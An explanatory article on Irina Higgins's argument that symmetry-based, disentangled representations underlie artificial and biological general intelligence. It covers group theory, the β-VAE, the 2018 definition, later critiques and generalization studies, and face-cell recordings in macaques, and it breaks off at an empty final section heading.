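# Irina Higgins's argument that symmetries underlie artificial and biological general intelligence

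## From separating factors to a definition by symmetry, 2013 to 2021

Irina Higgins is a machine learning researcher whose work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concerns how machines and brains represent what they perceive. A representation is the vector of numbers, or the set of neural firing rates, into which a system turns its input. In a 2022 review, Higgins, Sébastien Racanière and Danilo Rezende argued that a good representation mirrors the symmetry transformations of the world. These are reversible changes that leave some property of interest unaltered, as when someone slides a cup across a table and it remains a cup. The argument grew out of research on disentangling, which tries to make separate parts of a representation encode separate aspects of the world.

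This work concerns what form a representation should take if it must serve many tasks, some not yet known. For example, a classifier that only tells cups from plates does not need the cup's position, but a robot arm that later relies on the same representation will need it.

### Invariance, equivariance and groups

A program that names objects should output "cup" for a photograph of a cup taken from above, even after the photograph is rotated by a quarter turn. Let x be the picture, g the rotation and g·x the rotated picture. The naming program F is then invariant, meaning that F(g·x) = F(x). A program H that reports the direction in which the handle points should instead be equivariant, meaning that its output rotates with the picture, so H(g·x) = g·H(x). The same rotation g acts on the picture on the left-hand side and on the direction on the right. An invariant code permanently loses the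 angle, while an equivariant code keeps it, and later tasks that don't need it can ignore it.

Mathematicians describe collections of such transformations as groups. A square has eight symmetries: rotations through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and reflections in the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals. They form the group D4. Performing any two in succession has the same effect as one of the eight. When combining three in order, it doesn't matter whether one starts with the first two or the last two. The rotation through 0 degrees does nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. A group acts on a set when each element moves the members of the set so that (gh)·x = g·(h·x) and the do-nothing element leaves every x in place. D4 can act on the corners of a square, the pixels of a square photograph or a vector of numbers. The same group can act on different sets,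 which makes it possible to compare a change in the world with a change in a code.

In D4, the order of operations matters. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the square's top right corner to the top left, and a left-right reflection then moves it back. If the reflection comes first, it moves the corner to the top left, and the quarter turn then moves it to the bottom left.

Other groups split into parts that do not interfere. The direct product G₁ × G₂ consists of pairs (g₁, g₂), one element from each group, which combine component by component, so a transformation from G₁ and one from G₂ give the same result in either order. Moving an object and resizing it about its own centre are an example. D4 cannot be split this way. Its eight elements are the four rotations, each with or without a reflection, and the corner example showed that the order of a reflection and a quarter turn matters.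 No other split works either, because the factors would need two and four elements. Order never matters in groups that small, so it would never matter in their product.

### From independent factors to the β-VAE

Early work on disentangling did not use this algebra and relied on intuition to decide what counts as a factor. Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, gave the example of a photograph of a face. The person's identity may dominate the pixels, but it is irrelevant to reading the expression. A code with separate parts for identity and expression could be used both to recognize the person and to read the expression, whereas an invariant code would serve one task at the expense of the other. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation Learning*, described the idea in statistical terms. They wrote that the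 factors that explain the data tend to change independently, and that only a few change from one moment to the next. They advised separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as practical. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) described success at this as "almost like pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, turned the intuition into a training method that needs no labels. They modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over possible codes z, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises

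L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is an average over codes drawn from q(z|x). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution departs from a fixed prior p(z). The prior is as plain as possible: a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each coordinate, all coordinates independent. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins and colleagues raised β above 1.

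*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation of why this helps. It treats each coordinate of the code as a noisy channel. A coordinate that follows the prior whatever the image carries no information and adds nothing to the divergence. Encoding any information about the image increases the divergence, and β sets how heavily that increase is penalized. When β is high, the model does best to encode only the most useful information. For pictures of small shapes, that is position, because a shape drawn a few pixels off matches the original badly. To test this, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors and slowly increased the amount of information it could encode. Below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model encoded only position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats, and shape and orientation later.

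This explains the order in which factors enter the code, but not why each factor gets its own coordinate. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) points out that rotating a fixed code, which would blend the factors across coordinates, does not change the value of the objective, yet β-VAEs consistently align their coordinates with the factors. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because different factors need different precision. The encoder's distribution allows no correlation between coordinates, so it can set precision only one coordinate at a time, and mixing position and size in one coordinate would waste capacity. If they are right, the separation is due in good part to this restriction, a simplification made for convenience in the design of VAEs. In a simple test on images of a single blurred blob, a plain VAE spread the blob's two position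 coordinates over four dimensions of the code, while a β-VAE used two.

For a larger test, Higgins and colleagues generated 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares in varying positions, sizes and orientations. They drew pairs of images that shared one factor and differed at random in the rest, then trained a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from the average difference between the codes. It was right 99.23% of the time with a β-VAE (β = 4) and 61.58% with a plain VAE. A high score may not mean that the codes line up with the underlying factors, because principal component analysis, an old linear method that the paper says does not generally do so, reached 84.9%. Higher β also tends to blur the reconstructions, and it can lose factors that alter only a few pixels.

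### The 2018 definition

In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) replaced the loose notion of a factor with a subgroup of symmetries. They followed the example of physics. Since Emmy Noether's theorem tied each conservation law to a continuous symmetry, physicists have learned a great deal about systems by studying their transformations.

Let W be the set of possible states of the world, and let G be a group of symmetries that acts on W and splits as G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. A state produces an observation, such as an image, and the system turns the observation into a code in some space Z. Call the whole route from state to code f. The representation is disentangled, with respect to that particular split of G, if three conditions hold:

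1. G also acts on Z.
2. f is equivariant: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every g in G and every w in W.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that only Gᵢ changes Zᵢ, and every other subgroup leaves it as it was.

Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with an object that moves on a grid and changes colour, but position and size work just as well. Suppose an object sits on a circular track with twelve places, numbered 0 to 11, and can double or halve in size without limit. One subgroup consists of steps around the track, the other of doublings and halvings. An object at place p with size s has the code f(p, s) = (p, log₂ s), so an object of size 4 at place 11 has the code (11, 2). One step forward moves it to place 0 and changes its code to (0, 2), and doubling its size then gives (0, 3). Doubling first and then stepping gives the same result. Steps change only the first number, and doublings and halvings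 change only the second, so all three conditions hold.

The code (p, log₂ s + p²) loses no information, and the group still acts on it, but a step also changes the second number, by an amount that depends on the object's position. No choice of axes fixes this, so the code is entangled. The code (p + log₂ s, p − log₂ s) meets the definition of disentangled, even though each of its numbers mixes position with size. A step moves it along the direction (1, 1) and a doubling of size moves it along (1, −1). The definition is less strict than the earlier idea of one factor per coordinate, because it does not require the parts of Z to line up with the coordinates.

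The definition is stricter in another respect. A disentangled code must keep all of a solid object's rotations together in one part, though it can still separate them from colour. This is because rotations about three perpendicular axes do not commute, so the group of three-dimensional rotations is not the direct product of the groups of rotations about each axis.

The definition has two weaknesses. First, it is relative to a chosen split, and a group may split in unhelpful ways, some of which mix position and colour. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and leave finding it to later work. Second, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) prove in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that a code which assigns the same vector to every state satisfies all three conditions, so a useful code must meet a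 separate requirement to preserve information.

A stronger version, the linear disentangled representation, requires every transformation to act on the code as a matrix. The code (p, log₂ s) doesn't qualify, because adding 1 to a number is not a linear operation. The code (cos 30p°, sin 30p°, s) does, because a step forward rotates the first two numbers by 30 degrees and a doubling multiplies the third by 2. An agent with such a code can predict the result of an action with a single matrix multiplication, which Higgins and colleagues expect to be much easier to learn than an arbitrary rule. However, the code needs two numbers for position instead of one. A linear rule can only multiply a single number by a constant, and a real constant that restores the number after twelve steps must be 1 or −1, which can distinguish at most two positions. For the same reason, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues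 use four numbers for an object on a grid that wraps around in both directions, although two are enough to describe the state.

### Obstacles to learning, and actions that do not fit

The β-VAE and its successors learn from unlabelled images alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. For example, suppose that position and size are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Then the same is true of (position + size)/√2 and (position − size)/√2. A world whose true factors were these two mixtures could produce exactly the same distribution of images. A code that separates the factors of one world entangles those of the other, and there is no way to tell from the images which world produced them. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent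 factors with a probability density, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it holds even with infinitely many samples. Favouring one solution requires either an assumption built into the method or a regularity in the data that the method happens to match. Real data may well have such regularities, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice.

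The experimental results, however, were not encouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (the role β plays) together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A badly tuned model with a lucky seed often scored higher than a well tuned one with an unlucky seed, and without labels there was no dependable way to tell which runs had been lucky.

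Their finding on data efficiency matters more for Higgins's wider argument. They compared a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples with its accuracy after 10,000, and higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with faster learning. They add that this result needs careful interpretation because the models they trained did not disentangle reliably in the first place. The study hardly refutes the promised benefit, but it failed to confirm it on simple images and one kind of task.

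Higgins and colleagues, who published their definition the following month, cited the theorem and suggested that an agent could get round it by acting on the world to discover which properties stay the same under which transformations. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues showed that learning a representation that fits the symmetry-based definition requires some such interaction. For example, an object's colour might cycle from red to green to blue in one world and from red to blue to green in another. Still pictures from the two worlds can be identical, but the same symmetry acts differently in each, so a code that is equivariant in one is not equivariant in the other. To tell the worlds apart, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation.

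They also built a learner of this kind, a VAE with one trainable matrix for each action. On a small wrap-around grid, its matrices came very close to the ideal ones, but the researchers had fixed in advance which entries of each matrix could change, so that horizontal and vertical moves acted on separate parts of the code. Without this constraint, the learner still found a linear, equivariant code through interaction, but not a disentangled one. To test whether disentangled codes are useful, they trained a classifier to infer which action had led from one state to the next. Disentangled codes did better when data or classifier capacity was limited, by a margin they call not very substantial.

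Both results concern learning. The definition also has a problem, because every element of a group must have an inverse and many actions have none. An agent cannot undo eating an item, for example. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2025) worked out exactly when an agent's actions form a group. They count two sequences of actions as the same if both lead to the same result from every starting state. The actions then form a group if and only if every action is possible in every state and each has a single counterpart that undoes it from any state.

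That last requirement is easy to break. On a two-by-two grid that wraps round at the edges, an agent has four distinct actions, counting combinations of moves, and they form a group. Dean and colleagues then place a wall between the two cells of one row. An agent in the left cell that moves right hits the wall and stays where it is, while an agent in the right cell that moves right goes round the edge into the left cell. Both starting points now lead to the same cell, so no single action can undo the move from both, even though the agent can always retrace its last step. The wall raises the number of distinct actions from 4 to 26. An agent on a small circular track with one item to eat has 64.

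Dean and colleagues show that the equivariance condition, f(a·w) = a·f(w), keeps its form when actions have no inverses, provided that every action is possible in every state. They also adapt it to cases where some actions are unavailable, and generalise the definition of disentangling. The framework is purely formal and leaves open how much a learner would gain from it. Part of the appeal of symmetry was that a few rules could describe a whole world, and that appeal is weaker when four cells and one wall require 26 distinct actions instead of four.

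## The 2022 argument and what it says about scale

The 2018 definition describes a symmetry-based code but gives little reason to think that brains or machines need one. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) supply that reason in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*. They write mainly for neuroscientists and use machine learning results to persuade them to look for symmetries in the brain. Their argument has four steps.

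1. Intelligence evolved in a physical world, and physics also constrains which tasks are worth solving. It is useful to know how to handle rocks, water or electricity, and much less useful to know how to handle an arbitrary region of space. A representation that reflects physical structure should therefore help with natural tasks in general.
2. Physicists discover stable objects by studying which transformations leave them unaltered. By Noether's theorem, for instance, conservation of energy follows from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time.
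3. A learner that must handle many tasks cannot know in advance which changes a later task will ignore. It should therefore keep information about each kind of change in a separate part of its code instead of discarding it.
4. A symmetry built into a learner reduces what it must learn from examples.

Higgins and colleagues add that a skill carries over better to new situations when it depends on few variables, and that a representation with separate parts makes those variables easy to pick out. They conclude only that representations reflecting the world's symmetries "may be a plausible alternative" to the ones that deep classifiers learn.

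### How much a built-in symmetry saves

Symmetry reduces the number of cases a model has to learn. For example, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 black-and-white pictures of four by four pixels. A left-right reflection leaves 256 of them unchanged and pairs the other 65,280 with their mirror images. A model built to give mirror images the same answer therefore has 32,640 + 256 = 32,896 cases to learn, or about half. The eight symmetries of D4 put most pictures into groups of eight, which leaves 8,548 cases, or 13%. This is slightly more than an eighth because pictures that are themselves symmetric fall into smaller groups. Large photographs almost never have such symmetry, so their fraction is very close to an eighth.

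Higgins and colleagues illustrate the same point with a cube of data points. One reflection cuts the cube in half, and further symmetries reduce it further. They add that generalization and transfer also improve, because the model automatically recognizes transformed versions of what it has seen.

Building in a symmetry helps only if the transformation doesn't change the correct answer. A half turn changes a 6 into a 9, so a digit classifier with all of D4 built in could not distinguish them. D4 also reduces the number of cases by at most a factor of eight, however large the images are. Larger groups can reduce it further. For example, designers can approximate all the rotations of a flat image with N evenly spaced ones, which reduces the number of cases by up to a factor of N, though Higgins and colleagues warn that very large groups can require a lot of computation.

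### Three ways to get a symmetric representation

A designer can build the symmetry into the architecture. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, shifting the image shifts the output of each convolutional layer. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, reordering the inputs to an attention block reorders its outputs in the same way. Designers often stack equivariant layers H and finish with an invariant one, F. The whole stack is then invariant, because F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x)). If H is not equivariant, the first equality can fail, so the stack is no longer guaranteed to be invariant. Researchers have built symmetries into models of protein folding, quantum chemistry and other scientific problems.

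Another option is data augmentation, in which the designer adds rotated, reflected or otherwise transformed copies of the training examples and lets the model learn the symmetry. Higgins and colleagues accept that this greatly improves data efficiency in image classification, but claim that it is "usually less effective" than building symmetries into the model architecture. They cite six papers from 2016 to 2021 for this claim, but give no figure for the difference and do not discuss whether it would persist with far more data and computing power.

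The remaining option is to change the training objective so that it favours equivariant codes, as the β-VAE and its successors do approximately. Higgins and colleagues write that because these methods do not optimize for symmetry directly, "they are not principled and struggle to scale". For instance, when an object rotates through a full turn, the code often does not return to its starting point.

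### Weak points in the steps

The argument uses the word "symmetry" in two senses. In physics, a symmetry is a transformation that leaves the laws unchanged, while in the discussion of learning it is one that leaves the answer to a task unchanged. The two often coincide, as when someone slides a cup along a table, but not always. Higgins and colleagues count a change of size as a symmetry because it preserves an object's identity, but it is not a symmetry in the physical sense: an animal scaled up to twice its height weighs eight times as much, but its bones have only four times the cross-section to carry the weight. Conversely, the laws of physics are the same in every direction, but turning a cup upside down matters when the task is to carry coffee in it. Noether's theorem also covers only continuous symmetries, so it does not apply to D4 or to the reordering of a transformer's inputs.

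A weaker version of the argument still holds. Separating the changes that are irrelevant to many tasks is sensible, but the tasks determine which changes those are, and physics is only a source of candidates.

Higgins and colleagues concentrate on vision, which they describe as one of the most studied senses in both fields, and largely leave out reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Their argument extends from vision to general intelligence only if physics shapes all useful tasks, as they claim. That claim is least convincing for tasks such as proving a theorem or drafting a contract, whose symmetries owe little to physics. For example, renaming a variable throughout a proof leaves the proof valid.

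Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher with a doctorate in cognitive psychology, raised a doubt about the kind of separate parts this case relies on in Imbue's podcast interview *Andrew Lampinen, DeepMind* (2022), published shortly before the review. Lampinen was "very skeptical of the notion of a disentangled representation as such" and thought researchers should tie the notion much more closely to a context and a goal. Another of Lampinen's remarks, about image classifiers, gives an example. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, can rely on texture far more than people do. This may work well for the ImageNet test, since the textures carry real information, but it would work poorly for someone who also wants to recognize cartoon lions.

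This challenges the assumption that one way of dividing up the world will suit all goals. It does not refute Higgins and colleagues, who advise keeping information precisely because goals vary. The 2018 definition also left open which division to use, since it defined disentangling relative to a chosen split of the symmetry group.

### Do disentangled models handle new combinations?

If a code has separate parts for shape and position, a model that has seen squares on the left and hearts on the right should be able to handle a square on the right. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021). They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and a related method to reconstruct generated images, and withheld some combinations of factors such as shape and position. In the easiest test on flat shapes, they divided each of five factors into three ranges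 and withheld one of the 243 combinations. Every model reconstructed the missing images. In a harder test, they withheld all squares in the right half of the picture, and every model failed. The entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had already seen there.

The degree of disentanglement did not affect whether a model passed. To check whether better codes would have helped, Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true factors. The decoder's overall error was lower, but it still could not generate the missing combinations. Montero and colleagues suggest that all the models succeed on the easy test because the missing images closely resemble images in the training data.

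Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, studied the opposite task of inferring the factors from an image. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches, training on about 30% of the images and testing on the rest. All the approaches performed poorly when the test images contained factor values or combinations withheld from training, and performance dropped most on photographs of real objects. One of the 17 approaches used a network with rotations built in, so building symmetry into the architecture did not solve the problem either, although Schott and colleagues note that symmetry under three-dimensional rotation is hard to build into a network that takes flat images as input.

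Schott and colleagues' results on disentangling are mixed. Models trained to disentangle did worse on the withheld images than networks trained directly on the labels. Among the disentangling models, however, the more disentangled ones tended to do better (a correlation of 0.63). When they substituted a perfectly disentangled code, generalization was almost perfect. That result is almost guaranteed, because such a code already contains the right answers, at most reordered or with their signs flipped. The models did usually get the other factors right when a single factor went outside its training range, which is evidence in favour of separate parts.

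These results leave open whether the learned code itself breaks down on new combinations. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined models that were highly disentangled on their training data and found that it does. After training without squares on the right, an encoder placed such squares among the codes for other shapes. Moving a square from left to right therefore changed the shape part of the code as well as the position part. The 2018 definition requires equivariance for every state and every transformation, so these models were not fully disentangled by that definition.

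Defenders of the symmetry argument can fairly say that most of these experiments tested imperfect versions of the representations they recommend. But the methods that were supposed to produce those representations failed to do so. The defense also does not explain why a decoder failed when it received the true factors.

More recent work suggests that the structure matters but need not come from a disentangling objective. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to name two properties, such as colour and shape. The classifiers handled new combinations better when the training data included more colours, shapes and combinations, but not when it only added images of the same combinations. With enough variety, the network's code became additive: the code for a red square was roughly a vector for "red"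 plus a vector for "square". They prove that when a code has this form, seeing each value in two combinations can be enough to learn all the rest, which for ten colours and ten shapes means seeing 20 of the 100 combinations.

A year later, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the same researchers (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) asked what a code must look like for a simple linear classifier trained on a few combinations to work on all of them. For ten yes-or-no properties, the training set might contain just 11 of the 1,024 combinations. They prove that if the classifier succeeds, and makes the same predictions whichever suitable training set is used, then the code must be a sum of parts, one per property, that vary at right angles to each other. Large image models such as CLIP and DINO have this structure to some degree,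 and those with more of it tend to handle new combinations better.

That is close to the linear disentangled representation of 2018, which gives the symmetry argument some support. This supports the form of the code but not any of the special methods of obtaining it, since none of these networks had a disentangling objective. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) still calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations unclear, especially when factors interact in the image.

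### Scale in the review and in a 2020 interview

Higgins and colleagues write that deep learning methods trained on single tasks "still struggle with data efficiency, transfer and generalisation" when applied to new problems, and they blame representations that have discarded information. They later add poor robustness to these faults, and judge it increasingly unlikely that representations like those of deep classifiers are the answer for general intelligence. They are criticising a kind of representation and training, and they do not forecast the limits of larger models. Their criticism does not clearly apply to a large language model, which learns by predicting text and which people then use for many tasks.

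Higgins and her coauthors credit part of the success of convolutional networks and transformers to built-in symmetries, so they don't set symmetry against the architectures that researchers have scaled up. They cite the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer both for attention's symmetry under reordering and as an example of a successful "black-box" model. The deep classifiers they criticize are often convolutional networks, so by their own account a network can have one symmetry built in and still learn a poor representation. When they mention scaling, they say that disentangling methods, the approach they favor, struggle with it.

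Higgins was much more direct in an interview on the Finding Genius Podcast. The interview dates from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, as she describes everyone as stuck at home and mentions a conference early that year as one of the last held in person. She defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can solve pretty much any task at least as well as a human. When the host, Richard Jacobs, asked whether it needed more than extra layers and data, she said it needed a breakthrough and that "we probably won't reach AGI just with the methods that currently exist".

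She explained that a model has three main components: its data, its architecture and its objective, the goal that training optimizes. She thought the objective mattered most. In supervised learning the goal is easy to state, because the model only has to match a teaching signal. In unsupervised learning nobody knew the right goal, and she thought the missing step was to find one that produced good representations. Her own work on disentangling was aimed at finding such a goal, but she did not mention symmetry.

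Jacobs then asked what current systems could do with unlimited data and computing power. Higgins expected them to do well at repetitive tasks that people perform quickly and without much thought, but still to struggle with abstract reasoning, such as solving a mathematics problem or working out how best to run a democracy. Her forecast about mathematics has since proved wrong. Her claim about objectives is harder to judge, because it allows that scale could work very well once the objective is right.

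Higgins makes a milder claim in the abstract of her talk *What is disentangling and does intelligence need it?* She writes that deep learning remains far from the generality, robustness and data efficiency of biological intelligence, and suggests that explicit unsupervised representation learning may narrow the gap. She does not say that more data and computing power would fail to narrow it.

### Later work as Irina Jurenka

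Higgins presented the symmetry argument again in an invited talk at a 2022 workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. By then she was also working on language models, and with Antonia Creswell and Murray Shanahan she wrote *Selection-Inference* (2022), which splits logical reasoning into small steps. A language model first selects the relevant statements, then draws an inference from those alone. For example, it selects the statements that Harry is furry and that furry things are big, then infers that Harry is big. The method structures the reasoning procedure but not the model's internal representations.

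Higgins now publishes as Irina Jurenka. Her OECD biography, *Irina Jurenka*, lists the same Oxford doctorate and undergraduate psychology award as earlier biographies of Higgins. According to the OECD biography, she is a research director at Google DeepMind and leads a team that builds AI to improve learning. Her early work, according to the same biography, drew on neuroscience and physics to study how intelligence represents information. She is the first author of *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), part of a Google-wide effort to adapt AI models for teaching.

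## Evidence from the brain

Higgins and colleagues end their 2022 review with evidence that brains may use symmetry-based representations. Much of it comes from inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the primate brain's object-recognition pathway, and especially from its face patches, regions dense with cells that respond to faces.

### Example cells and axis cells

If faces differ only in width and hair length, each face can be plotted as a point on a plane. An exemplar cell fires most for the face at one preferred point, and less for faces further from it. An axis cell has a preferred direction instead. Its firing rate is r = c·f + c₀, where f lists the features of the face, c holds the cell's weight for each feature and c₀ is a constant. If all the weight is on width, the cell fires faster as the face gets wider, and hair length has no effect.

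Researchers can distinguish example cells from axis cells by recording their responses to altered faces. Widening the preferred face further makes an example cell fire less and an axis cell fire more, so an axis cell responds most strongly at one extreme and most weakly at the other. Changing only the hair makes the example cell fire less but doesn't affect the axis cell, so two faces that look nothing alike can produce the same response in an axis cell. Higgins and colleagues associate example cells with invariant codes and axis cells with equivariant ones.

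Their first evidence from IT cortex is a 2005 study by Kayaert and colleagues, who showed macaques simple shapes that varied in curvature, tapering and aspect ratio. The responses of many IT cells rose or fell steadily along these dimensions. Each cell responded strongly to its preferred dimension and significantly less to the others, whereas an ideal axis cell's response would stay flat along the others. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone then found, in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe* (2009), that cells in the middle face patch most often had ramp-shaped responses to the geometry of facial features.

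Chang and Tsao ran the fullest test in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and described each face with 25 numbers for shape and 25 for appearance, which is what remains after every face is warped to the same shape. They generated 2,000 faces from this 50-dimensional space and showed them to two macaques while recording from 205 cells. Of these cells, 106 were in the middle patches and 99 were in the anterior medial patch (AM), the last stage of face processing in IT cortex.

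Each cell's response rose steadily along its preferred axis and stayed flat at right angles to it. This held even for AM cells that respond to only a few individuals, which researchers had thought were tuned to example faces. Chang and Tsao also made faces that looked very different but produced identical responses in a single cell. With a linear readout of all 205 cells, they could pick out the face a monkey had seen from a set of 40 about 75% of the time.

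Rossion and Taubert (2017), in a commentary on *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, objected that the rival theory of one cell per face was a straw man, because researchers had long proposed that populations of cells encode individual faces. This objection weakens the popular claim that the study had cracked the code, but it does not undermine the ramp-shaped responses the study reported. The exemplar model is also broader than the theory of one cell per face, and Cao and colleagues (2025) still treat it as a viable alternative to feature coding.

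A more important limitation for the symmetry argument is that Chang and Tsao's result left open whether the axes of different cells follow a few shared factors or point in unrelated directions. Any cell whose firing is a weighted sum of features automatically has a preferred axis, because a weighted sum rises fastest in exactly one direction. The average cell in their study responded to about six of the 50 dimensions.

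### Matching single cells to a β-VAE

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (2021), Higgins, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained without labels learns the same axes that single cells encode. They reused recordings of 159 AM neurons in two macaques that had viewed 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained β-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs. A β-VAE compresses an image into a few nearly independent numbers, each the output of one unit, and reconstructs the image from them.

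To compare units with neurons, they used a measure they call alignment. For each neuron they fitted a regression that predicts its firing from all the units and sets unhelpful weights to zero. Let p_d be unit d's share of the total weight, ignoring signs, and let D be the number of units. The neuron's score is

1 − H, where H = −Σ p_d log_D p_d.

H is 0 when a single unit carries all the weight and 1 when all units share it equally. The model's alignment is the average of these scores, with neurons that have larger regression weights counting more.

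With two neurons and two units, alignment is 1 if each neuron copies a different unit. Rotating the neural code by 45 degrees makes one neuron fire in proportion to the sum of the units and the other in proportion to their difference. Each neuron then depends equally on both units, so alignment drops to 0. A rotation of only 10 degrees would already lower it to about 0.39. The neurons still carry the same information after the rotation, and the usual measures miss the change. Explained variance stays the same because regression still predicts the neurons perfectly, and representational similarity analysis gives the same result because it compares the distances between faces in the code, which do not change.

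Higgins and colleagues checked this on the real data by replacing the neurons with random mixtures of them, and alignment fell almost to the level of a random code. To estimate a realistic ceiling, they scored subsets of up to 50 neurons against the whole population. These subsets did not reach 1, because several neurons encode similar things. The β-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from those of the subsets.

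No rival model came close. The rivals included:

- Chang and Tsao's handcrafted face model.
- VGG-Face, a face-recognition network trained on 982,803 images.
- A classifier with the same encoder as the β-VAE.
- An ordinary autoencoder and an ordinary VAE.
- Two standard linear methods, principal and independent component analysis.

This comparison used 51 of the most disentangled β-VAEs from a set of 400, ranked by a score that uses no neural data. Across all 400, more disentangled models aligned better with the neurons (a correlation of 0.96). This correlation is the strongest evidence in the study that disentangling itself matters, since the models differed only in β and their random starting points.

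The researchers then tried to redraw 62 faces that the monkeys had seen but the models had not. They paired each β-VAE unit with the single neuron that best tracked it on the other 2,100 faces, predicted the unit's value from that neuron alone, and passed the predicted values to the model's decoder. Twelve neurons were enough to produce recognizable faces, while the ordinary VAE needed 27 and the autoencoder 30. When 300 people ranked the results, they preferred both VAEs to the autoencoder but showed no significant preference between the two, so the β-VAE's advantage over the ordinary VAE was that it used fewer neurons.

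The match covers only part of the neural code. The alignment score ignores neurons that a model cannot explain at all, so a model can score well while explaining little of the population's activity. Only about 10% of the neurons had a single β-VAE unit that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the handcrafted model. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their units do not fully describe faces, and attribute this to the small training set. The units' meanings are also less clear than labels such as "age" and "gender" suggest. Given 17 options, an average of 32% of raters chose the most common label for a unit, compared with 12% expected by chance.

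### Similar geometry without dedicated cells

Outside the face patches, there is no similar evidence that each cell encodes one factor, but there is evidence of something like the same geometry. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Each image had its own correct action, and a correct response earned a reward for some images but not others. Every 50 to 70 trials the context switched without warning, and the rules for all four images changed. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one or more images, they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they had inferred the switch.

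For instance, Bernardi and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the context from rewarded trials and tested it on unrewarded ones. Such a decoder succeeds only if a change of context shifts the neural code in roughly the same direction in both kinds of trial. Just before each new image appeared, decoders for context and the previous trial's reward generalized to conditions left out of training in all three areas, and decoders for the previous action did so in the two prefrontal areas. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, context decoders generalized less well, while the accuracy of ordinary context decoding did not change significantly.

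Few cells responded to only one variable. Most responded to several, which would give a low alignment score against the task's variables. But a linear decoder works equally well after the whole code is rotated, so mixed cells can support the same generalization as dedicated ones. This supports the claim that each factor has its own direction in the population's activity, which is weaker than the claim that each factor has its own neuron. The 2018 definition requires only the weaker claim, so the one-to-one match in the face patch goes beyond what it predicts.

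Even the weaker claim holds only approximately. The four combinations of context and reward can be pictured as the corners of a square. A straight line can separate the two contexts, or rewarded trials from unrewarded ones, but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one corner moves out of the plane, a flat surface can separate those pairs too, and the decoders for context and reward can still generalize. The recorded codes were distorted in this way, and they allowed significantly more divisions than a perfectly factorized code that generalized equally well. The distortion benefits an animal that must respond to particular combinations, so exact factorization may not suit a flexible brain.

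This kind of geometry can arise without a disentangling objective. The 2022 review cites Johnston and Fusi (2021), who showed that disentangled representations can arise in networks that learn many diverse tasks from labelled examples. In a small demonstration, Bernardi and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 by whether they were odd or even and whether they were above 4. The network developed a geometry similar to the one in the monkeys. The odd-even division must have come from the task rather than the shapes of the digits, because a 1 looks no more like a 3 than like a 2.

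The review presents the multi-task result as a biologically plausible route to disentangled codes. The result also offers a rival explanation to physical symmetry, because the tasks alone can supply the factors. Experience with a task affects IT cortex too. *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Suzuki and Tanaka, 2011) compared monkeys' IT cells after different training histories and found that steadily rising or falling responses developed through long practice at telling similar shapes apart.

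### Tests in people and in other recordings

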